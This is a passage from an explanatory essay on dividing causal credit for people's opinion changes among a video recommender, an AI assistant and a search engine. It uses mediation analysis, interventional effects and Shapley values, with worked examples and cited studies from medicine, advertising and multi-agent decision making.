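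If each path is measured with all the others closed, the effects don't generally add up to the total. In the running example they are 4, 6 and 2 points, which account for only 12 of the 20. Daniel and colleagues note that these versions are still often the easiest to interpret, for example when "closed" means the standard medical treatment.

Daniel and colleagues also define an average over all 24 decompositions, which resembles the Shapley value and gives parts that add up to the total effect. They know of no experiment that would give such an average an intuitive meaning when there are two or more intermediate steps.

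The choice of decomposition doesn't always make much difference. Daniel and colleagues used data on 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk to study the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure. The intermediate steps were body mass index and the level of a liver enzyme, which body mass can affect. Heavy drinking raised blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg. The interactions were weak, so all 24 decompositions gave similar results. The direct effect ranged from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg, and the effect through the enzyme alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg.

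Sampling error was a much larger problem in that study, since the 95 percent intervals for the direct effect ran from about 1.4 to about 9 mmHg. An analyst with similar data on AI systems would gain more from recruiting more people than from deliberating over which decomposition to report. In the running example, though, the choice of decomposition matters a great deal because interactions produce 8 of the 20 points.

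### Asking and not asking at once

A second intermediate step makes the cross-world problem worse. To measure the path through the assistant alone, the analyst must estimate how the assistant's answer affects someone who searches only as much as they would have without asking. This treats the person as having asked the assistant when they form an opinion, but as not having asked it when they decide whether to search. Gao and colleagues explain that data can't determine such a quantity, because the same step would need two different values at once.

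This remains true even if the analyst has measured every common cause. Daniel and colleagues trace the difficulty to the correlation between a person's intermediate step in one world and their step in the other. In their study, this was the correlation between a man's body mass if he drank heavily and his body mass if he didn't. No data contain information about this correlation, so they tried values from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), and the results barely changed.

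An analyst can avoid the problem by dividing the effect into three parts instead of four: the direct effect, everything that passes through the assistant, and whatever passes through search alone. Under the usual assumptions, data can determine these three parts. The analyst then knows how much influence the assistant passed on, but not how much of it came from the answer and how much from the searches that followed.

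Gao and colleagues use the same idea to extend the four-way decomposition to ten parts, because the clips, the assistant and search can interact in pairs or all together. In the parts that involve mediation, searching always follows from whatever the person did with the assistant, so no part requires the person to have both asked and not asked. In the running example, seven of the ten parts are zero. The other three add up to the full 20 points. They are a direct effect of 4, a pure indirect effect of 8 through the assistant and the searches it leads to, and a mediated interaction of 8 that depends on both the clips and what followed them.

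### Drawing the intermediate step at random

Interventional effects are the main alternative to natural effects. They are defined by assigning people's intermediate step at random, in the proportions that researchers observe with or without the exposure, so they don't depend on what each person would have done if their exposure had been different.

In the group where half the people would ask without the clips and everyone asks with them, researchers could show everyone the clips and flip a coin to decide who asks the assistant. The average movement would be (16 + 4)/2 = 10 points, regardless of who would have asked without the clips. The interventional direct effect is therefore 10 − 3 = 7 points, and the indirect effect is 16 − 10 = 6 points. Unlike the natural effects, these figures are the same for all three rows of the earlier table, and an experiment could check them.

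*G-Computation to Causal Mediation Analysis With Sequential Multiple Mediators* (Tai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to estimate all four paths through two intermediate steps. It still requires the assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes, but it doesn't require a cross-world assumption. The approach can also be used when the exposure causes something that affects both the intermediate step and the outcome, such as the anger that the clips provoked.

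The drawback is that the results no longer describe what happens to individual people. Suppose nobody asks the assistant without seeing the clips, and half the people ask after seeing them. Suppose also that an answer moves half the people by 20 points and doesn't affect the rest, and that the clips have no direct effect.

| Whom the answers move | Actual effect of the clips | Interventional indirect effect |
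|---|---|---|
| The people who ask | 10 | 5 |
| The people who don't ask | 0 | 5 |

If the people who ask are the ones the answers persuade, the clips raise the average by 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If the answers would persuade only people who never ask, the clips change nobody's opinion. Randomly assigning who asks breaks any link between asking and being persuadable. In either case, a quarter of the people then both ask and are persuaded, so the effect is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points.

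An interventional effect can be positive even when no individual's opinion changed through that path. It can also understate a path's effect, and the interventional effects may not add up to the ordinary total effect. Tai and colleagues regard cases like these as "extremely pathological" and say that the interventional and ordinary totals are usually very similar.

That may be reasonable for viruses, but it's less convincing for chatbots. People who follow up a clip with a question are probably more open to the answer than people who scroll past, which is a mild version of the case in the top row. An interventional analysis would then understate the hand-off. It would still correctly predict the effect of choosing people at random and prompting them to ask, but people rarely mean that effect when they talk about the influence the clips actually had.

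### Systems that feed each other

So far, influence has moved only from the clips to the assistant to search. But the person's searches and clicks may change which clips the recommender shows. The recommender is then both a cause of the conversation with the assistant and one of its effects. None of the formulas above can handle this, because they require each cause to come before its effects. Ikram and VanderWeele note that the usual notation represents each variable at a single moment, and Daniel and colleagues leave out cases where it is unclear which of two intermediate steps affects the other.

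Giving each system a separate variable for each period removes the loop. "The recommender" becomes the feed in week 1, the feed in week 2 and so on. The week 1 feed can affect the week 1 conversation, which can then affect the week 2 feed.

Leaving out the dates can divide the influence wrongly even when there are no interactions. Suppose each clip moves a person 1 point and an answer from the assistant moves them 6. In week 1, the person sees two clips and asks the assistant about them, which moves them 8 points. The answer leads them to click on several posts about road charges. In week 2, the feed shows them six clips, two because they watched the earlier ones and four because of the clicks. These move them another 6 points, for a total of 14.

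| | Directly from the clips | Through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One total for the month | 8 | 6 |
| Separate variables for each week | 4 | 10 |

Four of the eight clips appeared only because of the one conversation, so their 4 points passed through the assistant and back to the feed. An analyst who has only monthly totals counts all eight clips as direct influence, because tracing that path needs dated records.

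The sleep-reminder experiment on a short-video platform has this structure. Luo and colleagues divide the events into three periods: the platform's usual policy before the campaign, the users' reactions during it, and the recommendations after it. Any effect that persisted after the campaign had to come from something the campaign had changed in the algorithm or in the users, because the extra promotion had ended.

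The platform assigned the campaign at random, so the experiment establishes its total effect, including a 2.18 percent rise in overall use during the campaign week. But the platform didn't randomize the later recommendations. Luo and colleagues argue that the algorithm had adapted, based on which categories of video users saw afterwards and how the effect differed between users. This evidence makes their explanation more plausible, but it can't show exactly how much of the lasting increase came through the feed and how much came from users' new tastes.

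Tai and colleagues likewise treated a single quantity as two variables. They studied whether hepatitis C changes the activity of hepatitis B and thereby affects liver cancer, using data from 2,878 people who carried the hepatitis B virus. They measured the amount of hepatitis B virus at the start and again later, and entered each measurement as a separate intermediate step. This let them separate the delayed effect of an early change from the effect of a change that persisted. The two effects were similar in size, as the early change appeared to lower the odds of cancer by about 13 percent and the persistent one by about 8 percent.

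Dated variables multiply quickly, however. Daniel and colleagues give the number of decompositions for *n* intermediate steps as (2ⁿ)!, which is 40,320 for three steps. Three systems over four weeks make 12 variables. If the first week's feed is the cause under study, the other 11 are intermediate steps, and the number of decompositions has nearly 5,900 digits. In practice, an analyst would have to combine most of the steps and study one or two hand-offs, such as the one from the first clip to the first question.

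A week may also be too long. If someone sees a clip, asks a question and runs a search on the same evening, weekly records don't show which came first. Shorter periods fix this but add variables, and different people may use the systems in different orders.

In *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in a 9,340-patient trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide. Before dying, a patient could have a major cardiovascular event, damage to small blood vessels, both in either order, or neither. Each kind of event changed the risk of the other, so the natural effects couldn't be determined from the data.

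They therefore recorded the time of each event and looked at the risk of moving from one state to the next. For each move, they could use the risk from either the drug group or the placebo group. Switching only the risk of a first cardiovascular event to the drug group's level reduced the predicted number of deaths, while switching the risks of death had no detectable effect. So the drug seems to have prevented deaths mainly by preventing cardiovascular events.

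One could apply the same method to people who move between a feed, an assistant and a search engine, given dated records from all three. The method measures the effect of changing one path while the others stay as they were, and these effects don't generally add up to the total effect. Deng and colleagues get effects that do add up by averaging over the orders in which the changes could be made.

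## Averaging over every order: the Shapley value

A system's Shapley value is its average credit across all switching orders, the orders in which an analyst could add the systems in a calculation. In each order, a system gets credit for the points it adds when the analyst includes it.

### Six orders and their average

Three systems have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 switching orders. If the recommender goes first, the assistant second and search third, the recommender adds 4 points, the assistant adds 12 (from 4 to 16) and search adds 4 (from 16 to 20). The other orders work the same way.

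| Switching order | Recommender | Assistant | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, assistant, search | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Recommender, search, assistant | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Assistant, recommender, search | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Assistant, search, recommender | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Search, recommender, assistant | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Search, assistant, recommender | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 7.67 | 9.67 | 2.67 |

Every row adds up to 20, because each system's credit starts where the previous system's credit stopped. The averages therefore also add up to 20, apart from rounding. Any weighted average of the rows would too, as Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values*, so a correct total is no evidence that the six orders should be weighted equally. These orders exist only in the calculation, so the shares don't depend on which system the person actually used first.

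The usual formula groups the orders by which systems come before system *i*:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |T|! × (*n* − |T| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(T with *i*) − v(T) ].

The sum covers every combination T that leaves out *i*. There are *n* systems on the list and |T| systems in T, and *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the systems in T come before *i*. The recommender comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. It comes second after the assistant in a sixth, and second after search in a sixth:

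(1/3 × 4) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/3 × 12) = 7.67.

A quicker way to get the same answer is to credit each system with the effect it has alone, plus an equal share of every interaction term that includes it. The 6-point term between the recommender and the assistant adds 3 points to each, and the 2-point term among all three systems adds ⅔ of a point to each.

- Recommender: 4 + 3 + ⅔ = 7.67.
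- Assistant: 6 + 3 + ⅔ = 9.67.
- Search: 2 + ⅔ = 2.67.

This rule copes well with duplicated causes. If the recommender and the assistant present the same argument, and the person moves 10 points whether one system or both present it, each removal effect is 0 and neither system gets any credit. The interaction term is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10, so each system's Shapley value is 10 − 5 = 5 points, which is a more sensible division.

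### Four axioms and only one rule

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a uniqueness result. It is the only rule that meets four requirements, or axioms, for every possible effect table:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the combined effect.
- Symmetry: two systems that add the same number of points to every combination of the others get equal shares.
- Null player: a system that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
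- Additivity: if one table is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of their shares.

The running example shows why the axioms leave only one answer. Its effect table is the sum of five simpler tables. In one of them, every combination that includes both the recommender and the assistant produces 6 points, and every other combination produces none. Search is a null player in that table, so it gets nothing. The recommender and the assistant are symmetric, so they get equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to 6 points, so each gets 3.

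Three of the other four tables each contain one system's separate effect, which is credited entirely to that system. The last contains the 2-point interaction among all three systems, which is divided equally among them. By additivity, each system's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all five tables, which gives 7.67, 9.67 and 2.67.

Dropping any one axiom lets in other rules. Each alternative below breaks exactly one.

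| Rule | Recommender | Assistant | Search | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7.67 | 9.67 | 2.67 | None |
| Removal effects | 12 | 14 | 4 | Efficiency |
| One fixed order: recommender, assistant, search | 4 | 12 | 4 | Symmetry |
| Equal division of the combined effect | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Null player |
| In proportion to what each does alone | 6.67 | 10 | 3.33 | Additivity |

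The mathematics is undisputed, but Shapley derived his result for dividing the winnings of a game. Anyone who uses it to divide a causal effect has to explain why causal credit should satisfy the same axioms.

### Do the axioms describe causes?

The null player axiom is the easiest to accept, because a system that changes nothing in any combination has no effect to be credited with. But group averages can hide effects on individuals. If an assistant moves half of its users up 10 points and the other half down 10, whatever other systems they use, it is a null player in the table of averages even though it moved every user.

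Additivity mostly ensures that the shares are consistent, whether the analyst divides outcomes separately or adds them first. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a person's answers to two questions. On one question, the recommender moves the person 4 points and the assistant does nothing. On the other, each moves the person 2 points alone and they produce 10 together. Dividing the change in proportion to the effect each system has alone gives the recommender 4 + 5 = 9 points if the analyst treats the questions separately, but 10.5 if the analyst adds them first. The Shapley value gives 9 either way.

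For the same reason, the average of people's individual Shapley values equals the Shapley value of their average table. But additivity doesn't let us infer each system's credit for an action from its credit for a change of opinion. If the person signs a petition when their rating is 55 or more, the recommender and the assistant each get half the credit for the signature and search gets none, whatever their shares of the rating.

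Symmetry is harder to defend. Suppose the recommender shows a clip that merely mentions road charges, and the assistant then makes a false claim about them. Neither alone would move the person, but together they move the person 10 points. The effect table would be the same if the clip contained the false claim and the assistant merely mentioned road charges, so symmetry gives each system 5 points in both cases.

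A defender can answer that the falsehood matters for blame, not for causation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the causal shares are equal. If two people lift a piano that neither could lift alone, it doesn't follow that each did half the lifting. The table contains no reason to favor one system, and symmetry treats this as if it showed that they contributed equally. Symmetry also applies to the entries on the analyst's list, so merging two products into one entry can change what counts as equal treatment.

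Efficiency may be the most questionable of the four. When players win money in a game, somebody has to receive it, but a change of opinion doesn't have to be credited to anyone. An analyst could report that the recommender alone moves the person 4 points, the assistant alone 6 and search alone 2, and that 8 more points appear only when systems work together. That accounts for all 20 points without assigning the joint ones to any system. Heskes and colleagues start from the premise that efficiency is a sensible requirement for any attribution method. It is sensible if the task is to divide the total, but the analyst still has to justify dividing it.

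Requiring a full division can also produce shares that mislead people about what to do. In *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments*, Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues (2022) applied the Shapley value to three randomized experiments that Amazon Music ran at the same time for two weeks in July 2021. Each showed new editorial content to some users. Together, the experiments lowered the click-through rate by 1.27 percent compared with running none of them.

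Because users had different combinations of experiments, Buchholz and colleagues calculated Shapley values within each combination and weighted them by how many users had it. The three experiments' shares were −10.19, +7.93 and +0.99 percent, which add up to −1.27 percent. They concluded that the platform should disable the experiment with the −10.19 percent share. But they also reported that its harm disappeared when the other two experiments were active. About 66 percent of users had both of those active.

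Suppose, in a simpler invented case, that feature X alone lowers clicks by 20 percent, feature Y alone does nothing, and the two together do nothing. The Shapley values are −10 for X and +10 for Y. But if every user has both features, disabling X changes nothing, despite its value of −10. Whether Amazon would have gained from disabling its experiment depends on the removal effect among the people who had it, and a Shapley value doesn't measure that.

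### The case for a common rule

Defenders of the Shapley value have a good reply to some of these objections. If people are going to divide the effect anyway, they need a rule, and the alternatives give whoever runs the calculation too much freedom. Janzing and colleagues average over orders because relying on a single order "introduces arbitrariness." In a lawsuit over the running example, the recommender's owner would choose an order that starts with the recommender, which gives it 4 points, while the other side would choose one that ends with it, which gives it 12. Averaging over all the orders prevents either side from choosing the order that favors it.

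The rule also affects how companies behave. Dalessandro, Stitelman and colleagues (2012), in *Causally Motivated Attribution for Online Advertising*, describe how an ad seller can exploit last-touch attribution by placing many cheap ads low on web pages, where people rarely see them. Such an ad is often the last to load before a purchase, so its seller gets credit for sales that other ads produced. *Beyond the Last Touch* finds that paying by Shapley value raises advertisers' profits compared with last-touch, but at the expense of the publishers that sell the ad space. It also often makes ad allocation less efficient.

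These are reasons to adopt the Shapley value as a convention, as friends might agree to split a restaurant bill equally. They are good reasons in a payment scheme, where everyone can accept the rule before anyone knows whom it favors, but they don't show that the recommender caused 7.67 of the 20 points.

### One formula, several effect tables

Adopting the convention still leaves open the large choice of how to fill in the effect table, because the axioms produce a single answer only for a given table. Each way of filling it in leads to a different kind of Shapley value, as Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*.

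In the hand-off example, the person asks the assistant about road charges only after seeing the clips. The analyst has to decide what "the recommender alone" and "the assistant alone" mean when the person's use of one depends on the other.

| How the analyst treats asking | Recommender alone | Assistant alone | Both | Recommender's share | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person asks only if the analyst makes them | 4 | 6 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
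| The analyst switches access on, and the person decides whether to ask | 4 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| The person decides, unless the analyst makes them ask | 16 | 6 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| As in the row above, but the recommender always goes first | 16 | Not needed | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The top row holds use of the assistant fixed, so it leaves out the hand-off. In the next row, whether the person uses the assistant depends on the clips. Access to the assistant has no effect by itself, because this person wouldn't think to ask without the clips, and so 3 points of credit move to the recommender. Both splits satisfy all four axioms, as does the split of 13 and 3.

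The 13 and 3 are what Heskes and colleagues call causal Shapley values. To calculate them, the analyst sets the systems in each combination and lets everything else respond. Setting the clips leads the person to ask, so the recommender "alone" produces the full 16 points. Heskes and colleagues developed the method to explain machine-learning models' predictions, but the same calculation works for people.

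An analyst who filled in the table from usage logs would get another answer. If everybody who asks the assistant has seen the clips, the people who ask have an average rating of 56, and the assistant alone appears to add 16 points. The split is then 8 and 8. Parafita and colleagues illustrate the mistake with salaries. Learning that an employee has a degree may change the best guess about the employee's age, but granting someone a degree doesn't make them older.

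The bottom row is an asymmetric Shapley value, an idea from Frye and colleagues. It uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so it credits the start of a chain with everything that follows. Heskes and colleagues compare the versions using a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, which depends on the season. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average day is 10 degrees, the average winter day is 4, and each extra degree brings 10 more rentals. On a 13-degree winter day, the model predicts 30 more rentals than on an average day.

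If the analyst ignores the link between season and temperature, temperature gets all 30, just as it would on a 13-degree day in fall. The asymmetric version gives the season −60 and the temperature +90, because the day is 9 degrees warmer than winter days usually are. The causal version averages the two, giving the season −30 and the temperature +60. Heskes and colleagues think the better explanation may depend on the context. Some theories hold that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which fits the causal version. Others hold that people mostly credit or blame whatever started the chain, which fits the asymmetric version.

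A drawback of the asymmetric version is that a link with no strength can change the shares. Suppose the clips don't affect whether people ask, and the recommender and the assistant split their 16 points 7 and 9. If an analyst still lists the recommender as a cause of asking, the analyst can use only the order that starts with the recommender, and the split becomes 4 and 12.

Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed, fill in the table by the same kind of intervention as causal Shapley values. ("Do" is standard notation for setting a variable instead of observing it.) The analyst must know which variables affect which, and the data must determine the effect of every combination. The original method needed a separate formula for each combination and statistical models for each formula's terms. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole process and use it to simulate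 every combination. This saves a lot of work but can't recover an effect that the data don't determine, for instance because unrecorded curiosity led a person both to use the systems and to change their mind.

The advertising version is mainly about the baseline, which is what would have happened without the ad. Singal and colleagues propose a "counterfactual adjusted" Shapley value, which compares what happens after an ad with that baseline. INSEAD Knowledge's *Making Sense of Attribution in Online Advertising*, by one of the method's developers, gives the example of someone who already wants a product and clicks on a paid search ad, but might have bought it through an ordinary search result without the ad.

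In the petition example, 36 percent of people sign with both the recommender and the assistant, and 10 percent sign with neither. The two systems together therefore add 26 percentage points, so each should get 13. Dividing all the signatures between them would wrongly give each 18. The effect table already subtracts the 10 percent, since it starts from zero. Singal and colleagues have to estimate the baseline, and their model assumes that a customer's current state, such as "aware" or "interested," summarizes everything relevant in the customer's history. A person's current opinion probably doesn't summarize their history so completely, because two people with the same rating may have heard different arguments.

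### A clinician, an AI and a patient

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) combine mediation with the Shapley value in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They divide one action's effect on the outcome into the part that passes through the later actions of the agents (the decision-makers) and the part that passes through changes in the state of the world.

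The main example is a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician accepts it or chooses another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves the hospital earlier. In one simulated case, the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs called vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success.

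The method divides this effect of 0.82 in stages:

- Keep the original treatment at step 10, but make the AI and the clinician act afterwards as they would have acted following the override. The chance of success rises from 0 to about 0.374. This is the effect through agents, 45.6 percent of the total.
- Let the new treatment affect the patient as well. The chance rises to 0.82, and the additional 0.446, or 54.4 percent, is the effect through states.
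- Calculate the effect when only the AI's later actions change, when only the clinician's do, and when both do. The Shapley value then divides the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician.

The AI gets more of the 0.374 than the clinician does. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician could perhaps foresee the treatment's effect on the patient but not the AI's later responses. On that view, the clinician would receive 73.5 percent of the blame for the action, which implies that the AI's responses account for the other 26.5 percent.

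These percentages describe one simulated case, not an average. They also depend on changing the agents' actions before the patient's state. Measuring the effect through states first, with everyone's later actions unchanged, can give a different division. The Shapley averaging applies only between the agents, so the 45.6 and 54.4 percent are ambiguous in the same way as the direct and indirect effects of the clips.

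In a larger test, the researchers examined 8,728 alternative actions from failed treatments. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect of the AI and the clinician, while their separate effects did not, with discrepancies of up to 95 percent. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, reaching zero at complete trust, as it should, because a clinician who never intervenes can't pass on any influence through later actions.

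The method needs strong assumptions to replay a single case with one action changed. It treats each step as the result of what came before plus a random draw, and assumes that the draws are independent. It also assumes "noise monotonicity", which means that the analyst ranks the possible results of each step and a higher draw never produces a lower-ranked result. Without this assumption, models that fit the observed data equally well could disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Five other randomly chosen rankings led to similar conclusions in the sepsis simulation, but the researchers acknowledge that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice.

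Applying the method to a person's beliefs would require a model of at least four things:

- The person's state, including opinions, knowledge and trust in each source, at every step.
- How each clip, answer or search result changes that state.
- How the recommender, the assistant and search respond to what the person does.
- How the person decides what to watch, ask or search for.

A company could probably simulate how its own system responds, but nobody has a simulator of belief change comparable to the one for sepsis, which is itself a simplification. The survey experiments described earlier measure opinions before and after an exposure, not after each step of an ordinary month.

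The calculation can also fail to credit a system that affects the outcome only through others. In a second test by Triantafyllou and colleagues, a language model called the Planner directs two agents that deliver objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the Planner changed its instructions and sent that agent to a different place. The Planner still got no credit, because its instructions affected the score only through the agent's movements, and the calculation sets those movements separately. By the same logic, an assistant that only suggested search terms would get no credit for what the person then read, even if the person would never have searched otherwise.

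Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) do credit this kind of influence in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They adapt the Shapley value to measure how an agent's action changes its teammates' decisions, for example by opening a path that a teammate is then more likely to take. But their scores measure changes in how certain and how similar the agents' choices are, so an analyst couldn't add them to opinion changes measured in points.

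### The cost of a full table

A list of *n* systems has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for three systems, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. Counting three systems separately in each of four weeks gives twelve entries and 4,096 combinations. An algorithm by Parafita and colleagues greatly reduces the number of combinations a computer must evaluate, though that number can still grow exponentially.

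The usual shortcut is to draw switching orders at random and average each system's credit over them. Each order's credits add up to the combined effect, so the estimated shares do too. Storing the result for each combination saves time, because different orders often pass through the same ones. With twenty systems, 100 random orders involve at most 1,902 combinations instead of more than a million.

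This works well when a model can produce the outcome for any combination, but it is much less useful when each combination needs a separate group of people. With 500 people per group, 1,902 combinations would need 951,000 participants. A researcher who has only an experiment will have to keep the list of AI systems short.

With three systems and eight groups of 500 people, the Shapley values can be estimated quite precisely. Using the 25-point standard deviation from earlier, the standard error of the recommender's Shapley value is about 0.8 points. This is half the standard error for the effect of the recommender acting alone, because the Shapley value averages over all eight groups. Ranking the systems is harder. The assistant's share is 2 points larger than the recommender's, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so an experiment with 4,000 people could easily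 fail to establish which system gets more credit.

One small group can make these estimates much less precise. People who use only a recommender may be rare. If that group had 20 members instead of 500, the standard error of the recommender's share would rise from 0.8 to 2 points.

Bias is a bigger danger than chance error when the data come from logs. Dalessandro and colleagues consider it highly likely that the causal assumptions fail for records of advertising on several channels. If they do fail, the paper says, analysts should describe their results as measures of "channel importance" instead of causal effects. The Shapley formula doesn't correct biased estimates, and it can move an error to a system that the analyst measured perfectly.

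Suppose the analyst records the joint effect of the recommender and the assistant as 10 points instead of 16, and gets every other entry right. The recommender's share falls to 6.67 and the assistant's to 8.67. Search appears to add 10 points instead of 4 when it comes last, so its share rises from 2.67 to 4.67. The three shares still add up to 20, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

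## Testing whether any additive split is defensible

A strong test of an additive split is whether the shares stay the same when the systems are switched in a different order. The split in the running example fails this test, because the recommender's credit ranges from 4 to 12 points depending on the order, the assistant's from 6 to 14, and search's from 2 to 4. Checking that the shares add up to 20 is a weaker test, because shares from a mistaken effect table can also pass it.

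Banks face the same problem when they explain why a forecast of loan losses has changed. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe how analysts replace one input of the old forecast at a time, such as the loan portfolio or the economic scenario, and record the change at each step. The recorded changes add up to the total change in any order, but the amount credited to each input generally depends on the order.

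### When all the orders agree

For a fixed effect table, each system gets the same credit in every switching order if and only if every interaction term is zero.

A combination's effect is the sum of its members' separate effects and the interaction terms among them. If every interaction term in the table is zero, only the separate effects remain. Adding the recommender then adds its 4 points whichever systems are already present. Each of the other systems likewise adds its own separate effect, so every order of adding the systems gives the same split.

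Now start with a table on which all the orders agree. In some order the recommender comes first, where its credit is its separate effect, 4 points. Its credit must then be 4 points in every order. For any combination T of the other systems, there is an order in which exactly those systems come before the recommender, so the recommender adds 4 points to every such combination. The same reasoning applies to each system *i*:

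v(T with *i*) − v(T) = v(*i*).

Adding systems one at a time to form any combination therefore produces the sum of their separate effects. Each pair's combined effect equals the sum of its two separate effects, so every pairwise interaction term is zero. Since the same is true of three systems together and the pairwise terms are zero, the three-way term is zero too, and the same argument applies to larger combinations.

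When the orders disagree, it is because each interaction term goes entirely to whichever of its members the analyst adds last, since the term appears only once all of them are present. The recommender belongs to both the 6-point term and the 2-point term, so its credit can rise from 4 to 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. Search belongs only to the 2-point term, so its credit varies by only 2 points.

Comparing a system's credit in only the first and last positions can miss interactions. Suppose the separate effects are still 4, 6 and 2, but each pair has an interaction term of 3 and the three-way term is −6. The recommender adds 4 points when it comes first or last, but 7 when it comes second.

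Real estimates are never exactly zero, so the analyst also has to check their precision. With 500 people per group and the 25-point standard deviation used earlier, the gap between a system's separate effect and its removal effect has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95 percent interval would typically run from about 4 to 12 for the recommender's gap of 8 points, and from about −2 to 6 for search's gap of 2 points. An experiment with 4,000 people could therefore establish that the order matters for the recommender, but not whether it matters for search. Finding no significant interaction in a study of this size is weak evidence that the orders agree.

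The credit each system gets for a person's change can depend on the order of the systems even when the credit for the average change does not. For example, if the recommender and the assistant have an interaction of 6 points for half the population and −6 points for the other half, the average interaction is zero, so both orders give the same split of the average change.

An analyst could try to reduce the disagreement by allowing only some orders. Mei and Lin describe the Owen value, which averages only over orders that keep the members of each group together. If one company owns the recommender and search, the average covers the four of the six orders that keep those two together. It gives 7.5 points to the recommender, 10 to the assistant and 2.5 to search, compared with Shapley values of 7.67, 9.67 and 2.67. If the company owned the recommender and the assistant instead, the figures would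 be 7.5, 9.5 and 3. Mei and Lin advise choosing the groups before looking at the results, which at least prevents anyone from choosing a grouping for the results it gives.

They also require every combination in the calculation to be workable and meaningful, which can fail for AI systems. For example, if a search engine's results page and its AI summary are separate entries, the table needs a value for the summary without the search engine that produces it. Mei and Lin recommend merging inputs that depend on each other in this way.

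### When the exposure order changes the result

The exposure order, unlike the switching order that the analyst chooses, is a fact about the person. So far, the effect table has had one row for the recommender and the assistant together. Suppose a person moves 16 points if they see the clips before asking the assistant, but only 9 if they ask first, perhaps because a careful answer makes the clips less impressive. That row then has no single value, so the Shapley formula is undefined until the analyst specifies which exposure order the row describes.

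| Exposure order | Both systems | Recommender's Shapley value | Assistant's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips first | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Assistant first | 9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Half the people each way | 12.5 | 5.25 | 7.25 |
| 80 percent see the clips first | 14.6 | 6.3 | 8.3 |

Both systems get more credit in the bottom row than in the row above it, although the only change is in people's habits. The 7-point difference between the two sequences isn't clearly due to either system, unless one of them determines which system the person encounters first.

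Modeling the sequences makes the table longer. Three systems have 8 combinations but 16 possible sequences, counting those that leave some systems out. Five systems have 32 combinations but 326 sequences.

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that also sells advertising, has tried this. *Causally Driven Incremental Multi Touch Attribution Using a Recurrent Neural Network* (Du, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes its system, which handles the orders of about 300 million users and more than 200 types of ad. A neural network uses the ads a user saw in each of several periods, for a brand and its competitors, to predict whether the user will buy that brand's product. The prediction can therefore change if the same ads appear in a different order.

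The system then works out how much the brand's own ads raised the chance of a purchase and uses Shapley values to divide that increase among them. It credits each type of ad separately for each period in which it was seen, then adds up that type's credit across the periods.

In the running example, the entries could be "clips in week 1" and "assistant in week 2." Removing either leaves the other in its own week, so every combination has a definite sequence and value, which solves the problem of the undefined row. But the network predicts purchases from ads and doesn't predict which ads lead to which others. Deleting an early ad therefore doesn't delete any later exposure it prompted, and the calculation leaves out the hand-off between them.

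The network also uses later ads to predict earlier purchases. Du and colleagues explain that someone who has bought a product may stop searching for it, so an absence of later search ads can indicate a purchase. This is sensible for prediction, but a later ad can't have caused an earlier purchase. They also acknowledge that nobody randomized which ads people saw, so the model may credit an ad with sales to people who already wanted the product.

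Deng and colleagues accounted for order in the diabetes trial by treating each sequence of events as a separate path. An analyst could likewise treat "clips, then assistant" and "assistant, then clips" as separate paths throughout the analysis.

### Five parts of a combined effect

Once the exposure order is settled, the analyst can ask which splits are defensible. In a working paper, Weitze answers this question for two causes in sequence by breaking their combined effect into five parts.

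The clips and the assistant fit this setting. As in the mediation analysis, Y(*r*, *a*) is the rating with clips *r* and asking *a*, and A(*r*) is whether the person asks when left alone with clips *r*. The effects are still 0, 4, 6 and 16 points, with an interaction of 6.

| Part | Calculation | Person who would ask anyway | Person who asks only because of the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender's direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
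| Assistant's direct effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × A(0) | 6 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] × [A(1) − A(0)] | 0 | 6 |
| Direct interaction | Interaction × A(0) | 6 | 0 |
| Indirect interaction | Interaction × [A(1) − A(0)] | 0 | 6 |
| Combined effect | | 16 | 16 |

Four of these parts also appear in VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which divides only the effect of the clips. Weitze needs a fifth part, the assistant's direct effect, because he is dividing the effect of both systems.

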